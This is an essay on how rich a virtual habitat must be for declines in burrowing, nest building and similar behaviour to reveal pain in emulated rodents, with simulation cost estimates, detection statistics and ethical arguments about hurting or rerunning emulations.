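Dry sand has almost no cohesion, so a vertical wall of it can stand only to a height close to zero. A wall of soil with a density of 1,500 kg per cubic metre, a friction angle of 30° and a cohesion of only 200 pascals could stand about 9 cm high. The stability of a tunnel roof also depends on cohesion, but needs a separate calculation. If the virtual soil is too dry, even a healthy rat could dig all night and fail to make a burrow.

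A method that needs less computation, common in games and vehicle simulations, stores one ground height for each point on a map and lowers it wherever something digs. This can represent a pit but not a tunnel, because a tunnel has ground both above and below it.

### Cotton, paper and tearing

A simulator can represent a flexible fibre as a chain of short segments. Springs between the segments resist stretching, bending and twisting, and break when the pull on them exceeds a limit. To simulate tangling, the program must check which fibres are touching and calculate the friction between them. It must also check whether two fibres have crossed between time steps, or a thin strand could pass through another and the nest would fall apart.

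A metre of typical cotton fibre weighs about 0.17 mg, so a 2.5 g square of cotton contains roughly 15 km of fibre, or about 600,000 fibres if their average length is 25 mm. Dividing them into 1 mm segments gives about 15 million pieces, as many as the grains in the tube of sand, and each piece is also connected to its neighbours.

Paper strips are far simpler to simulate. Strips 3 mm wide, cut from ordinary office paper (80 g per square metre), weigh 0.24 g per metre, so 8 g makes about 33 m. Dividing that into 5 mm segments gives fewer than 7,000 pieces. Gaskill and colleagues found that C57BL/6 mice build better nests with paper strips than with pressed cotton, so paper may be the better choice for this strain anyway.

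Loose strips would not work for Garner and colleagues' shredding test, which measures how much cotton a mouse pulls from a hanging square. A programmer could instead model the square as about 500 tufts of 5 mg each, joined by bonds that break under tension. The simulator could then calculate the weight of the cotton still hanging without tracking individual fibres. A nest made from these tufts might not look or insulate like a real one, so this method would suit the shredding test better than a score for nest shape.

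The strength of the bonds would need to come from tests on real cotton. Weakening them until the emulated mouse shredded a normal amount could hide a problem, because a mouse that was weak or already in pain would then look well.

### Warmth

Heat takes much less computing than fibre. A simple model treats the mouse as a warm object that loses heat in proportion to the difference between its temperature and the air's:

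heat lost per second = (body temperature − air temperature) / insulation

Take a resting mouse with a body temperature of 37 °C. In air at 30 °C, the difference is 7 °C. At 20 °C it is 17 °C, so the mouse loses 17/7, or about 2.4 times, as much heat. To reduce the loss to what it would be at 30 °C, a nest must add enough insulation to satisfy:

17 / (mouse's insulation + nest's insulation) = 7 / mouse's insulation

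The nest therefore has to supply about 1.4 times as much insulation as the mouse's own fur and tissues. The program could estimate the nest's insulation from the thickness of material around the mouse and update it once a second, since a nest warms up over minutes. Simulating the air would capture draughts through gaps in the walls but take much more computing.

This calculation is useful only if the mouse can sense the resulting temperature. Rat v2's sensors measure joint position and movement, paw contact, balance and vision, but not temperature, so the rat would behave the same at 5 °C as at 30 °C. An emulated mouse would encounter a nest only as an obstacle unless it had temperature sensors, a body that burns food to produce heat, and brain circuits that respond to cold.

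### Daylight

A program can easily change a virtual lamp's brightness and colour through the day, for example to reproduce the two-hour twilights that Steel and colleagues gave their mice. Making the light look right to a rodent is harder. Merel and colleagues' rat sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Such images use red, green and blue channels designed for human eyes, whereas mice see red light poorly but can see ultraviolet.

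This difference could spoil a burrowing test. The mice tested by Shepherd and colleagues readily emptied a red tube, probably because the inside seemed dark to them. An ordinary virtual camera could show the inside of the same tube as brightly lit. The programmer would have to calculate how much light of each wavelength enters the tube and how strongly a mouse's eye responds to it.

Rat v2 also receives a depth map, which gives the distance to every point in view. A simulator can calculate this map without light, so the rat could still see the shape of its surroundings in complete darkness. To simulate night realistically, researchers would have to remove the depth map so that the rat relied on dim light, touch and smell.

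Even accurately simulated light would have little effect on the daily rhythm of current brain simulations. In a living mouse, light sets the internal clock in the hypothalamus, which the cortex simulation does not include. Researchers could switch the simulation's activity between "day" and "night" settings by hand, but the virtual mouse would then be active at dusk only because they had scheduled it.

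## How rich must a virtual habitat be for a decline to be readable?

A virtual habitat must be detailed enough that a healthy emulated rodent would dig, nest, groom or run in it, since otherwise there is no behaviour for pain to reduce. It doesn't have to copy a real cage in every detail, and how much detail it needs depends on the behaviour and on the animal's senses.

### Adequate and convincing environments

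*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes adequate simulated environments from convincing ones. An adequate environment gives the emulated brain enough input to become active, and lets it interact with its surroundings well enough for researchers to evaluate its state and function. A convincing environment is so close to reality that the emulated being would find it hard or impossible to tell the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the video-game engines and online worlds of the time, such as Second Life, were probably already adequate for testing, although these offered little besides sight and sound.

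Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that convincing environments may be necessary only for the long-term mental wellbeing of emulated humans or other mammals. A person might adapt to a merely adequate world, but would probably find it confining or unstimulating.

This division works less well when researchers want to measure wellbeing. Suppose an emulated rat finds its world confining and digs little from the first day. Researchers who compared its behaviour only with its own earlier behaviour would see no decline. An environment that is adequate for testing whether a rat can see can therefore be inadequate for testing whether it is distressed.

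The same problem affects the simulated body. Sandberg and Bostrom would simulate pain by activating nociceptors when a force or temperature became excessive, but they suggest that pain from simulated inflammation may be unnecessary. That is reasonable if the aim is only to get an emulation working, but much of the burrowing research in rats uses inflamed paws. A virtual rat built to this plan could burn its paw, but the paw could not stay sore for days, so the rat might keep digging after an injury that would stop a living one.

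Experiments with living mice in virtual reality show that an environment can be good enough for one behaviour and not for another. *MouseGoggles* (Isaacson, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a headset built for mice that walk on a treadmill with their heads held still. Ten mice learned over five days to lick at one place on a virtual track. In unrewarded test runs, they typically made 46% of their licks in the zone where they had learned to expect a reward and 29% in a comparison zone. Mice in earlier experiments had learned about as well with a projector.

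The researchers then showed a dark object rushing towards mice that had never used such displays. Nearly all the mice with headsets startled the first time, but none of those watching a projector startled immediately. Each group had only four to seven mice, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A researcher who had tested only learning would have thought the projector good enough for studying fear as well.

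The headset shows about 1.6 pixels per degree of view, which is very coarse by human standards, but mice can't see much finer detail than that. A convincing picture is therefore easier to make for a mouse than for a person. Convincing smells are probably harder to make for a mouse, because mice have about three times as many kinds of working smell receptor as people and depend on smell much more.

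### Four conditions for reading a decline

If an injured animal hardly digs, researchers need to know that it would have dug more when healthy. There are four ways this could be wrong. A healthy animal might be unable to dig in that habitat, or have no reason to. It might normally dig so little, or so irregularly, that a fall would not show. Or it might start digging and give up because the material does not feel right. Each possibility implies a condition:

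1. The animal can perform the behaviour.
2. It has a reason to perform it.
3. Its baseline is stable and well above zero.
4. It gets the sensory feedback that keeps the behaviour going.

A virtual rodent's ability to burrow or build a nest depends on its body as well as its surroundings. Baumann and colleagues describe mice emptying a burrowing tube by kicking and by coordinating their front and back legs. Nest building takes a wider range of movements. Gaskill and colleagues list carrying material in the mouth, fraying it with the jaws while jerking the head, placing individual strips, and pushing the walls out from inside. A virtual mouse that could walk but not grip with its jaws could not do most of these.

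One reason mice build nests is warmth. In *A Neuronal Hub Binding Sleep Initiation and Body Cooling*, researchers heated one end of a cage to 32 °C, left the other at 22 °C and put the bedding in the middle. During the first two hours of daylight, when mice normally settle to sleep, eight mice spent 73% of their time at the warm end and moved bedding there. A virtual mouse that lost no heat or never slept might have little reason to build a nest.

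A virtual mouse might build a nest even in a habitat without temperature, since living mice seem to keep some motivation to nest when they are warm enough. But leaving out temperature differs from simulating a comfortable one, because some temperature-sensing nerves fire even when a mouse is comfortable. A brain that received no such signals would be in a state that living mice never experience. Nobody knows how well it would nest, so a poor nest would be hard to interpret.

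The need for a stable baseline can be put into numbers. Suppose researchers measure burrowing in N sessions before an injury and M sessions after it, and the amount varies from session to session with a standard deviation of s. The smallest fall they can reliably distinguish from ordinary variation is roughly:

smallest readable fall = t × s × √(1/M + 1/N)

With ten baseline sessions, t is 2.26 if the researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. Suppose a rat's burrowing varies by 100 g from session to session. After a single session following the injury, the smallest readable fall is 2.26 × 100 × √(1 + 1/10), or about 237 g. A 30% fall is therefore readable if the rat normally removes 1,000 g, but even a complete stop is unreadable if it normally removes only 200 g. Averaging five sessions after the injury would lower the limit to about 124 g, which is enough to detect a complete stop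 in a rat that normally removes 200 g. The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent, which they may not be if the rat is still learning.

A baseline can also be too high if healthy animals always finish the task. In *Chronic Mild Unpredictable Stress and High-Fat Diet Given during Adolescence*, the researchers gave mice 250 g of pea gravel three hours before dark and weighed what was left after two hours and again the next morning. They considered the two-hour weighing more sensitive because mice are less active before dark.

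Sensory feedback is the least understood of the four conditions. Rodents can produce the basic grooming sequence without feeling their fur, but no comparable experiment seems to have tested which sensations keep a rat digging. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that realistic touch may need updating about a thousand times a second. If touch were updated at the far slower rate used for Eon's virtual fly, a virtual rat might feel gravel only as separate knocks, and it is unclear whether the rat would keep digging.

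The table applies the conditions to the four main behaviours. Most entries are based on the experiments with living animals, but the feedback column is based largely on reasoning.

| Behaviour | Ability | Reason | Baseline | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burrowing | Loose, heavy material; legs that can scrape and kick | Possibly shelter, possibly digging itself | Practice sessions; more material than the animal can remove | Weight and resistance against the paws; darkness in the tube |
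| Nest building | Material that tears and holds together; gripping jaws and paws | Heat loss, sleep and cover | Fresh material each time; constant temperature | Warmth, and the touch of the nest walls |
| Grooming | A flexible body; paws and tongue that reach the fur | Dirt or irritation on the skin; waking and going to sleep | A familiar habitat; recordings at the same time of day | Touch on the skin, though the basic sequence can run without it |
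| Wheel running | A wheel that turns freely | Apparently running itself | About a week to get used to the wheel; recordings at night | Leg position, balance and the movement of the wheel |

Wheel running is the easiest behaviour to simulate, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether inflammation in one paw reduces it. Grooming requires a detailed virtual body, though almost no detail in the surroundings. Current virtual rats have touch sensors mainly on their feet, so they could not sense an itch on most of their skin. Burrowing has the best evidence as a measure of pain in rats, which is a good reason to simulate gravel even though a wheel would be easier.

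### Would a tube of gravel be enough?

Living rats show the effect of pain even in very plain surroundings. In the eight-centre study, rats with inflamed paws burrowed less on average, although most of the test cages held little besides a tube of gravel.

The exact material may not matter much either. Zhang and colleagues found no detectable difference between materials in how much painful conditions reduced burrowing. If the material made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those they saw about two times in three (p = 0.66). This doesn't prove that the materials are equivalent, because about two-thirds of the experiments used gravel, leaving few that used anything else. But it gives programmers little reason to use years of computing time simulating sand when they could simulate gravel instead.

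These experiments don't show that something simpler than gravel would work in a virtual habitat. Every material tested had weight, moved when the rats kicked it and pushed back against their paws. Researchers haven't tested anything like a virtual tube whose contents vanish at a touch.

Simple surroundings can also make a decline clearer, because the animal has fewer other things to do. Gjendal and colleagues detected the effect of a grid floor on burrowing only in mice without their usual shelter and nesting material. A habitat with fewer objects also has fewer simulation errors that could deter the animal.

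However, living rats stay in these bare test cages only briefly. The rats in the eight-centre study spent an hour with the tube and then went back to a cage where they could eat, drink and sleep. An emulated rat with only a floor and a tube would live in the test apparatus permanently.

Researchers could avoid this by pausing the emulation between sessions, so that the rat was in the bare cage only when digging. The rat would then go straight from one session to the next without food or sleep, and would soon be tired and hungry if the model included those states. An inflamed paw would not have time to swell or heal unless the programmers changed it during the pause. Pausing might suit a single short test, but not an experiment meant to follow pain over several days.

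### What a bare habitat could hide

If a habitat allows only one behaviour, observers can miss pain that affects another. For example, an inflamed paw can reduce wheel running in mice, but it left burrowing unchanged in Shepherd and colleagues' experiments, so a habitat with only a burrowing tube would probably not have revealed the inflammation.

The same is true of behaviours that nobody planned to measure. A standard cage gives a rat little chance to dig or climb, so nobody would notice if it became too sore to climb. Emulations of laboratory animals may still use chances to dig and climb, even though their ancestors lived in cages for generations. *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories* finds little evidence that domestication removes natural behaviours, although it changes how often animals perform them and what triggers them.

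Bare surroundings may also distress the animal before any experiment begins. Cait and colleagues found more signs of depression in conventionally housed rodents. They also note that mice will cross electrified grids to reach a running wheel and that ordinary cages often cause abnormal repetitive behaviour. If an emulated rat were already distressed, its baseline might be too low to fall much further. Or it might dig repetitively because it had nothing else to do, which would make its baseline look healthy.

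Cait and colleagues found that results do not vary more among animals in enriched cages than among those in bare ones. Their data were mostly on diseases and signs of anxiety or depression, so burrowing could be different, but the finding removes the main evidence-based reason for preferring a bare cage, which is the concern that animals with more choices will behave less predictably. Less predictable behaviour would make s larger in the formula above and small declines harder to detect.

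The best arrangement may be one that many laboratories already use, in which the animal lives in a fairly rich habitat and takes a simple test at a fixed time. The home habitat would need shelter, nesting material, a wheel, warmth, and a normal day and night. For the test, the simulator could add a tube of gravel and temporarily close off everything else. It need not model the most computationally demanding materials, since paper strips can replace cotton and gravel can replace sand.

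### Measurement and welfare

A habitat that is rich enough for measuring distress may still be too poor to live in. Measurement needs only one or two informative behaviours that meet the four conditions, but welfare standards require more. *Bored at home?* notes that the European Union's directive on animal experiments calls for housing complex enough for animals to show a wide range of normal behaviour, and for social animals to live in groups. An emulated mouse might run on its wheel every night and still be worse off without companions.

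Getting a high baseline for nest building can conflict with keeping the mice comfortable. Gaskill and colleagues found the best nests in cages at 20 °C, where the mice were probably uncomfortably cool.

Sandberg has since put more weight on welfare. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he told a congress in New York that worlds like Second Life might prove too boring for emulations and need enriching. He also suggested it might be best to assume that an emulation could have the same mental processes as the original. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. Applied to housing, this principle would mean giving an emulated mouse whatever a living mouse needs, without waiting for proof that it would otherwise suffer.

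What helps a living mouse is a sensible starting point, but it will help an emulated mouse only if the emulated mouse can sense it. Soft bedding would do nothing for a mouse with no touch sensors on its belly. Programmers might fill a habitat with familiar objects and the animal might sense almost none of them.

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg recommends a "better safe than sorry" approach that could include virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the simulation. Leaving out pain systems would probably prevent a good deal of suffering, but researchers could not use the emulation to study pain. They would still have reason to measure its burrowing and nest building, because fear, illness or a poor habitat might distress an animal that could not feel pain.

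### A proposal for testing a habitat

The four conditions describe what a habitat must achieve. Researchers could test whether a particular habitat meets them by comparing the emulation with the animal it came from, then removing features of the habitat one at a time. This test is still a proposal because there is no emulated rodent to try it on.

Recording would have to begin before the scan, because scanning destroys the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the same order for neural activity. Researchers record it in the living animal, then use the recordings to set the model's parameters and check its output. They report that data on both structure and function from the same individual are exceptionally rare. Recording behaviour as well would be relatively easy, since it takes only cameras, a wheel counter and a weighing scale.

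The living animal should spend several weeks in a cage with everything the virtual habitat will contain. Programmers would then copy that cage, including its temperature and lighting, so that a difference in behaviour between the living and virtual animals could not simply reflect a difference in design. Researchers should make the last recordings close to the date of the scan, because behaviour changes with age.

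Occasional spot checks would not be enough. Makowska and Weary compared several part-day observation schedules with full 24-hour recordings. For climbing, watching five minutes in every 15 gave a good estimate. For burrowing, the only schedule that met their standard covered two hours in every three. The rats' digging bouts lasted from about a second to 13 minutes, which may be why short samples were unreliable. The rats also dug out of sight, so the researchers had to guess when some bouts had ended. A simulator could record exactly when each bout ended, but a comparison with living rats would still be limited by the accuracy of the recordings of those rats.

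Researchers should withhold some of the recordings from the people who build the emulation. If the builders could see all of them, they might adjust the model until it dug the right amount, and its match with the recordings would then prove very little.

Once the emulation was running, it would need time to settle. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that new emulations may have to learn to use unfamiliar bodies. The animal would probably also have been anaesthetised just before the scan, and anaesthetics can reduce burrowing in mice. Two weeks of settling in would take about 15 months at the speed of the mouse cortex simulation, so this stage may have to wait for faster computers.

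The emulation should not have to repeat the animal's movements minute by minute. Small random differences would soon make their behaviour diverge, and Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done. Researchers could therefore compare daily patterns: when each animal wakes, how long it spends on each activity, how long each bout lasts and what it does next. The living animal's variation from day to day would show how close a match to expect.

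Some of the statistical tools already exist. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* compares a virtual rat with recordings of living rats, measuring how varied its behaviour is and how closely its movements resemble theirs. The researchers generated 842 five-second runs at each setting. One version of their controller often moved realistically but tended to continue its initial behaviour. An emulated mouse with this fault could spend the whole night grooming and still look normal in almost any short clip.

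The simulator could add measurements that cameras cannot make. Wang-Chen and Ramdya describe fly research that used contact forces between body parts to estimate how vigorously the flies groomed. The same measure might show that a mouse was still washing for the usual length of time but pressing less hard.

If the emulation's daily pattern matched the record, researchers could start simplifying the habitat. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly suggest starting with the most detailed brain model available and finding out how far it can be simplified before the results change noticeably. Researchers would save the emulation's state and start several copies from it, each in a habitat missing one feature, such as heat loss, smell, shelter or the resistance of the gravel. If burrowing fell only in the copy without gravel resistance, the baseline depended on that resistance.

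Starting with a bare habitat and adding features would be harder, because if the animal didn't dig, the cause could be any of the missing features or a fault in the emulation itself. It would also put the animal in the worst conditions first.

Removing features one at a time would miss cases where one can stand in for another. A nest provides both warmth and cover, so a mouse might keep building if it lost one of these reasons to build and stop only if it lost both. With eight features, testing every single removal and every pair would take 8 + (8 × 7 / 2) = 36 runs, compared with 256 for every combination.

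Removing some features of the habitat has a known effect on living mice, so it tests the emulation as well as the habitat. Mice build poorer nests as their surroundings get warmer and burrow less in a transparent tube in a lit room. If the emulated mouse showed neither change, its baseline might match the record for the wrong reasons.

The removals should be short. Rats that lose an enriched cage show signs of distress within two weeks, so a long run could mix the immediate effect of having no shelter with the later effect of having lost one. Short runs would also limit the harm to the 36 copies, one per run, if they can suffer. Researchers could begin with features that living rodents regularly do without for an hour, such as food or bedding.

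Even an emulation that passed all these tests might not burrow less when in pain, because a healthy animal's daily pattern does not depend on the circuits that respond to a sore paw. Zanichelli and colleagues call for testing responses to controlled disturbances as well as normal behaviour. A grid floor would be a fairly mild disturbance, since it reduces burrowing in living mice without injuring them. To test the response to pain itself, researchers would have to hurt the living animal before the scan, record how its behaviour changed and recovered, and then do the same to the emulation.

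## When a virtual rodent stops burrowing, is it in distress?

An emulated rat that normally digs out half its gravel might one night leave the tube full. Pain could explain this, and so could fear, illness or another cause of distress. But the tube would also stay full if the habitat no longer prompted the rat to dig, or if the virtual body or emulated brain had a fault.

A software update might accidentally change the habitat, for instance by making the inside of the tube look bright, and living mice burrow less in a transparent tube. A body fault might be a stiff joint or a dead touch sensor in a paw. According to *Does whole brain emulation entail…*, an emulation can inherit a disorder from the original brain, or its builders can introduce one. Recordings from before the scan would help to tell which, because an inherited disorder should have reduced the living rat's digging too.

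Early rodent emulations will probably have many brain faults. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says that physical limits on recording whole brains will probably force builders of mammal emulations to extrapolate from partial data. Mandelbaum (2022) points out in *Everything and More* that a wiring map also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how neurons respond and affect mood and motivation. A rat emulated from a wiring map alone might therefore have no urge to dig, without feeling any worse.

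### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could stop and copy an emulation, disconnect its brain from its body, and read every signal between the two. The table lists tests that use these abilities to distinguish between each pair of explanations. Nobody has tried any of them.

| Possible causes | Test | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Distress or habitat | Put a copy saved when the rat was digging well into the present habitat | If the copy digs, the habitat is probably not to blame |
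| Distress or body | Disconnect the brain and send the body the motor signals from a night of normal digging | A sound body makes normal strokes; a faulty one may not |
| Distress or brain | Block signals from the nociceptors | If digging returns, the rat was probably in pain; if not, the cause could still be a brain fault, fear or illness |
| Habitat or body | Return the rat to the exact habitat where it used to dig | If digging returns, the habitat was at fault; if the rat also walks badly there, suspect the body |
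| Habitat or brain | Make a change with a known effect, such as cooling a mouse's cage | A sound brain should respond, in this case with a better nest |
| Body or brain | Compare the brain's motor signals with those from normal digging | Normal signals with weak strokes point to the body; missing signals point to the brain or to lost sensation |

Replaying old motor signals would not reveal a broken touch sensor, because the legs would still move. Researchers would also have to press each virtual paw with a known force and check what signal reached the brain.

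Blocking the nociceptors would not relieve fear, illness, or pain that arises within the nervous system, as phantom limb pain can. If digging did not return, researchers could remove other possible causes one at a time, such as a predator's smell or the chemical signals of an infection. A brain fault would become more likely if none of this helped and the rat also slept or explored abnormally.

A virtual rodent may stop burrowing because of both a technical fault and distress, since the fault can cause the distress. For example, if a virtual paw overlapped too far with a stone, the force pushing them apart could briefly become enormous, and the nociceptors would fire as if something had crushed the paw. Fixing the error would bring the digging back, and the researchers might record only a body fault, although the rat could have been in pain for days.

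### How much does one animal's score reveal?

Most of the evidence on burrowing compares groups, but anyone looking after an emulation needs to know about one animal. Zhang and colleagues found an average difference of 1.39 standard deviations between injured and healthy rats. Suppose that burrowing in both groups follows bell curves of equal width, and that researchers flag any rat scoring below the midpoint between the two averages. The midpoint is 0.695 standard deviations from each average, so:

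share of rats in pain that get a flag = Φ(1.39 / 2) = Φ(0.695) ≈ 76%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve lying below the point x standard deviations above its average. The curves are symmetrical, so the test also wrongly flags the remaining 24% of healthy rats. If 100 rats in 1,000 are in pain, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rats in pain | 76 | 24 |
| 900 healthy rats | 219 | 681 |

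Of the 295 flagged rats, 76 are in pain, so a flag is right about 26% of the time. A flag still raises the chance of pain from 10% to 26%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 3%. Flags are right more often when pain is more common, and would be right 76% of the time if half the rats were in pain.

Researchers could make flags more reliable by lowering the cut-off, but they would miss more pain. With a cut-off two standard deviations below the healthy average, only about 20 of the 900 healthy rats would get a flag, and a flag would be right about 57% of the time. But the test would catch only 27 of the 100 rats in pain.

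Even these figures are optimistic, because the difference of 1.39 comes from the time in each experiment when the effect was largest. If the difference on an ordinary day were 1.0, the midpoint cut-off would catch 69% of rats in pain, and a flag would be right only 20% of the time. Burrowing also varies so much between batches of rats that a cut-off chosen for one batch may not work for another. Muralidharan and colleagues advise using larger groups because of this variation, but that isn't possible when there is only one rat to assess.

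Comparing a rat with its own baseline would help more. Suppose the correlation between a rat's scores on two healthy days is 0.8, and pain lowers every rat's score by the same amount. Changes within one rat then vary less than differences between rats:

spread of changes = √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.63 standard deviations

The same fall of 1.39 is now 2.2 times the normal spread (1.39 / 0.63). A midpoint cut-off catches 86% of rats in pain. If 10% of all rats are in pain, about 41% of flagged rats are in pain.

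For emulations, the calculation also has to allow for technical faults. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 rats are in pain, another 100 don't dig because of a painless fault, and 800 are well. The original midpoint test would flag 76 of the rats in pain, all 100 faulty ones and 195 healthy ones, so only about 20% of the flagged rats would be in pain. The starting proportions are invented, because nobody knows how common either pain or faults would be.

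### Running the same night again

An emulation can provide a control that no living animal can. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes quick, exact reproduction as one of the most basic features of software. Researchers could save the rat's complete state every evening. If it failed to dig, they could rerun the night from that saved state with one thing changed, such as blocked signals from a sore paw. A living rat tested on another day is older and more practised, and its injury may have started to heal.

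Researchers would need to rerun the night several times with a change and several times without it, using slightly different random events in each run. If nobody changed anything, a program with no randomness would repeat the same night exactly. After a change, small differences would soon grow, so in a single rerun the rat might dig more or less by chance.

Suppose researchers want to know how much an inflamed paw reduces one rat's burrowing, and its score normally varies by 100 g from run to run. The calculation used earlier for sessions before and after an injury gives the smallest difference they could reliably detect:

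| Runs with an inflamed paw | Runs with a healthy paw | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 173 g |
| 8 | 8 | 107 g |
| 4 | 16 | 117 g |

If emulations can feel pain, each run with an inflamed paw may create another animal in pain. Comparing four painful runs with 16 healthy ones is almost as precise as comparing eight of each, so researchers could halve the number of painful runs by using more computing time for healthy ones.

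Ten painful runs are not obviously ten times as bad as one. *Replication Ethics* (2017) examines how much ethical weight several emulations of one brain should have. Runs have to differ to be useful as controls, so although someone might argue that two identical runs contain only one experience, that would be little reassurance here.

*Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive physics from the states of observers, rejects simple counting. On its theory, starting a simulation doesn't create an observer and shutting it down doesn't kill one. But it leaves open whether torturing a simulated observer makes somebody more likely to suffer, so even someone who accepts this unusual theory can't be sure that painful reruns are harmless.

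*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) objects to the irreversible loss of thoughts and perspectives, and concludes that deleting an emulation seems at worst like damage to property if copies of it survive. Sandberg similarly told Live Science that an emulation destroyed and restored from a backup might undergo only a "partial death", losing its memories since the last save. These arguments are about death rather than pain. Restoring a virtual rat to its state before an injury would remove its memory of the pain, but it would still have been in pain during the run.

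### Pain without a drop in burrowing

An emulated rat that digs normally could still be in pain. In the calculation above, 24 of the 100 rats in pain dug enough to avoid a flag. In Shepherd and colleagues' study, mice with an inflamed paw burrowed as much as before, and other mice resumed running while their paws were still sensitive. Zhang and colleagues describe burrowing as partly rewarding in itself, so an animal may keep doing it through moderate pain.

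Faults in the emulation could also hide pain. If signals of harm reach the parts of the brain that produce the unpleasantness of pain, but the model lacks the neuromodulators that normally reduce the urge to dig, the rat might keep digging while in pain. A missing neuromodulator could therefore cause either a false alarm or a missed case, depending on which one is missing.

Researchers might also hide pain without meaning to. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an emulated person called Emma. The company has an incentive to stop Emma from appearing to suffer, even if she still suffers. A laboratory that judged its virtual rats' welfare by their burrowing would have the same incentive. Its programmers could adjust the brain model until every rat emptied its tube, even though the rats might still be in pain.

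Monitoring the brain directly would be a useful second check, but it has a similar weakness. OpenMind could watch for brain states that correspond to pain in people. However, Emma would spend much of her training in states far outside the normal human range, which neuroscientists might not be able to interpret. A badly built virtual rat could also enter states that no living rat has ever been in.

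### Would a faithful copy feel anything?

A perfectly faithful emulation of a rat would dig less when its paw was inflamed, whether or not it felt anything, because it would reproduce the causes of the rat's behaviour. A drop in burrowing could show that the emulation was in the state that accompanies pain in a living rat, but not whether it felt anything.

People who think that feeling would survive the copying usually accept some form of functionalism, the view that a state counts as pain because of its causes and effects. A computer could have such a state as well as a brain could. *What Is a Mind?* defends this view by imagining that someone replaces one piece of a brain with a gadget that does exactly the same job. It argues that the person would speak and behave as before, and that it would be absurd to suppose their experience had changed. The piece must therefore have contributed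 to experience only by doing that job. The same reasoning applies to the next piece, and eventually to the whole brain.

The argument's weak point is the step from unchanged behaviour to unchanged experience. The gadget ensures that the person will go on saying "that hurts", so a sceptic can reply that the words would be the same even if the feeling had faded. The argument also applies only to a gadget that performs every function of what it replaces, so it gives little support to the claim that a virtual rat built from simplified neurons, with no neuromodulators, can feel pain.

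Mandelbaum compares three theories of what makes a state conscious:

| Theory | A state is conscious when | Could software qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thought | The mind has a thought about that state | Yes |
| Global workspace | Many other processes, such as reasoning and movement, can use it | Yes |
| Biological | The right kind of neural hardware produces it | Not ordinary software |

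The higher-order theory also raises doubts about whether living rats feel pain, since it is unclear whether a rat has thoughts about its own sensations. Someone who holds the theory might accept that software can feel pain in principle and still doubt that either the rat or its virtual copy does.

One argument for the biological theory, from the philosopher Ned Block, uses an experiment on memory. People briefly see three rows of four letters, and can report only three or four of the 12. But if a cue picks out one row after the letters disappear, they can report three or four letters from that row, whichever it is. Block concludes that people consciously see all the letters, although most never become available for report. If so, the global workspace theory is wrong that being conscious just means being available to other processes.

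This argument is stronger against the global workspace theory than for the biological theory. A different functional theory could place experience at an earlier stage of processing, before the mind selects what to report, and software could copy that stage too. Mandelbaum doesn't endorse the biological theory but considers it a serious possibility. He also describes a middle position, in which experience depends on the functional roles of things smaller than neurons, perhaps molecules. A very detailed emulation might then feel pain when a coarser one did not, even if both stopped burrowing.

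In 2025 Block asked whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, he sees views on which AI systems can be conscious as opposed to views on which simple animals can be. A virtual mouse is software modelled on an animal. Someone who attributes pain to mice because of their biology has little reason to attribute it to the virtual copy, but they would have more reason if they attributed pain to mice because of how mice process information.

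A virtual rodent might be badly off even if it feels nothing. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, asked how likely it is that a computer system with no experience could still have welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for it. One proposed basis for such welfare is having desires. On that view, a virtual rat that wanted to dig and could not would be worse off, although few people would call this distress if the rat felt nothing.

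Sandberg doesn't expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, or to find an easy way to prove it. He told Live Science that progress may require emulating a human, since people could then ask the emulation whether it was conscious or in pain. A sceptic need not be persuaded by a yes, because a faithful copy of someone who would say yes would say it too. An unexpected answer would be most informative, for example if an otherwise normal emulation insisted that it felt nothing.

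### Treating the copy like the original

Sandberg's principle of analogy, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. People can follow this principle without settling whether an emulated rat feels pain, because it only requires them to treat the emulation as they would treat a rat that might.

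Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, uses an example to show why uncertainty does not justify inaction. Two pest exterminators have sealed a building and are about to release poisonous gas when one of them hears what may be knocking inside. The sound might only be the wind, but releasing the gas without checking would be reckless. Bostrom recommends precautions, especially where they take little effort and few resources.

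If an emulated rat stops digging, researchers can easily pause it as a precaution. A paused program computes nothing, so on any theory that ties feeling to activity, the rat would feel nothing while researchers examined its saved state for faults and decided whether to restart it with a virtual painkiller. A living rat may stay in pain while people look for the cause. Three in four alarms might be false, but each would take only some time to check.

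The principle of treating an emulation like the original animal is harder to apply when the two differ. If a fault in the emulated brain caused a kind of distress that rats never experience, treating the emulation like a rat would not be enough. Sandberg also worries that researchers could end up supporting many "patients", flawed human emulations that they can't cure but aren't allowed to switch off. Most people would object less to switching off a flawed rat emulation, since laboratories already kill living rats that are suffering and can't recover.

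### Is it acceptable to hurt an emulation to test the measure?

Researchers can't be sure that burrowing reveals pain in an emulation unless they have seen burrowing decrease when the emulation should be in pain. The most direct test, described earlier, is to injure a rat before its scan and then injure its emulation in the same way. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has acknowledged that accurate virtual laboratory animals will probably require tests on living animals first.

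The main argument for the test is that it could protect later emulations. If burrowing turned out to be unreliable, laboratories that depended on it might overlook pain in thousands of rats. Doubt about whether emulations can feel does not weaken this argument as much as it first appears to. Let p be the probability that they can:

expected harm = p × emulations hurt × pain caused to each

expected benefit = p × later emulations helped × pain spared to each

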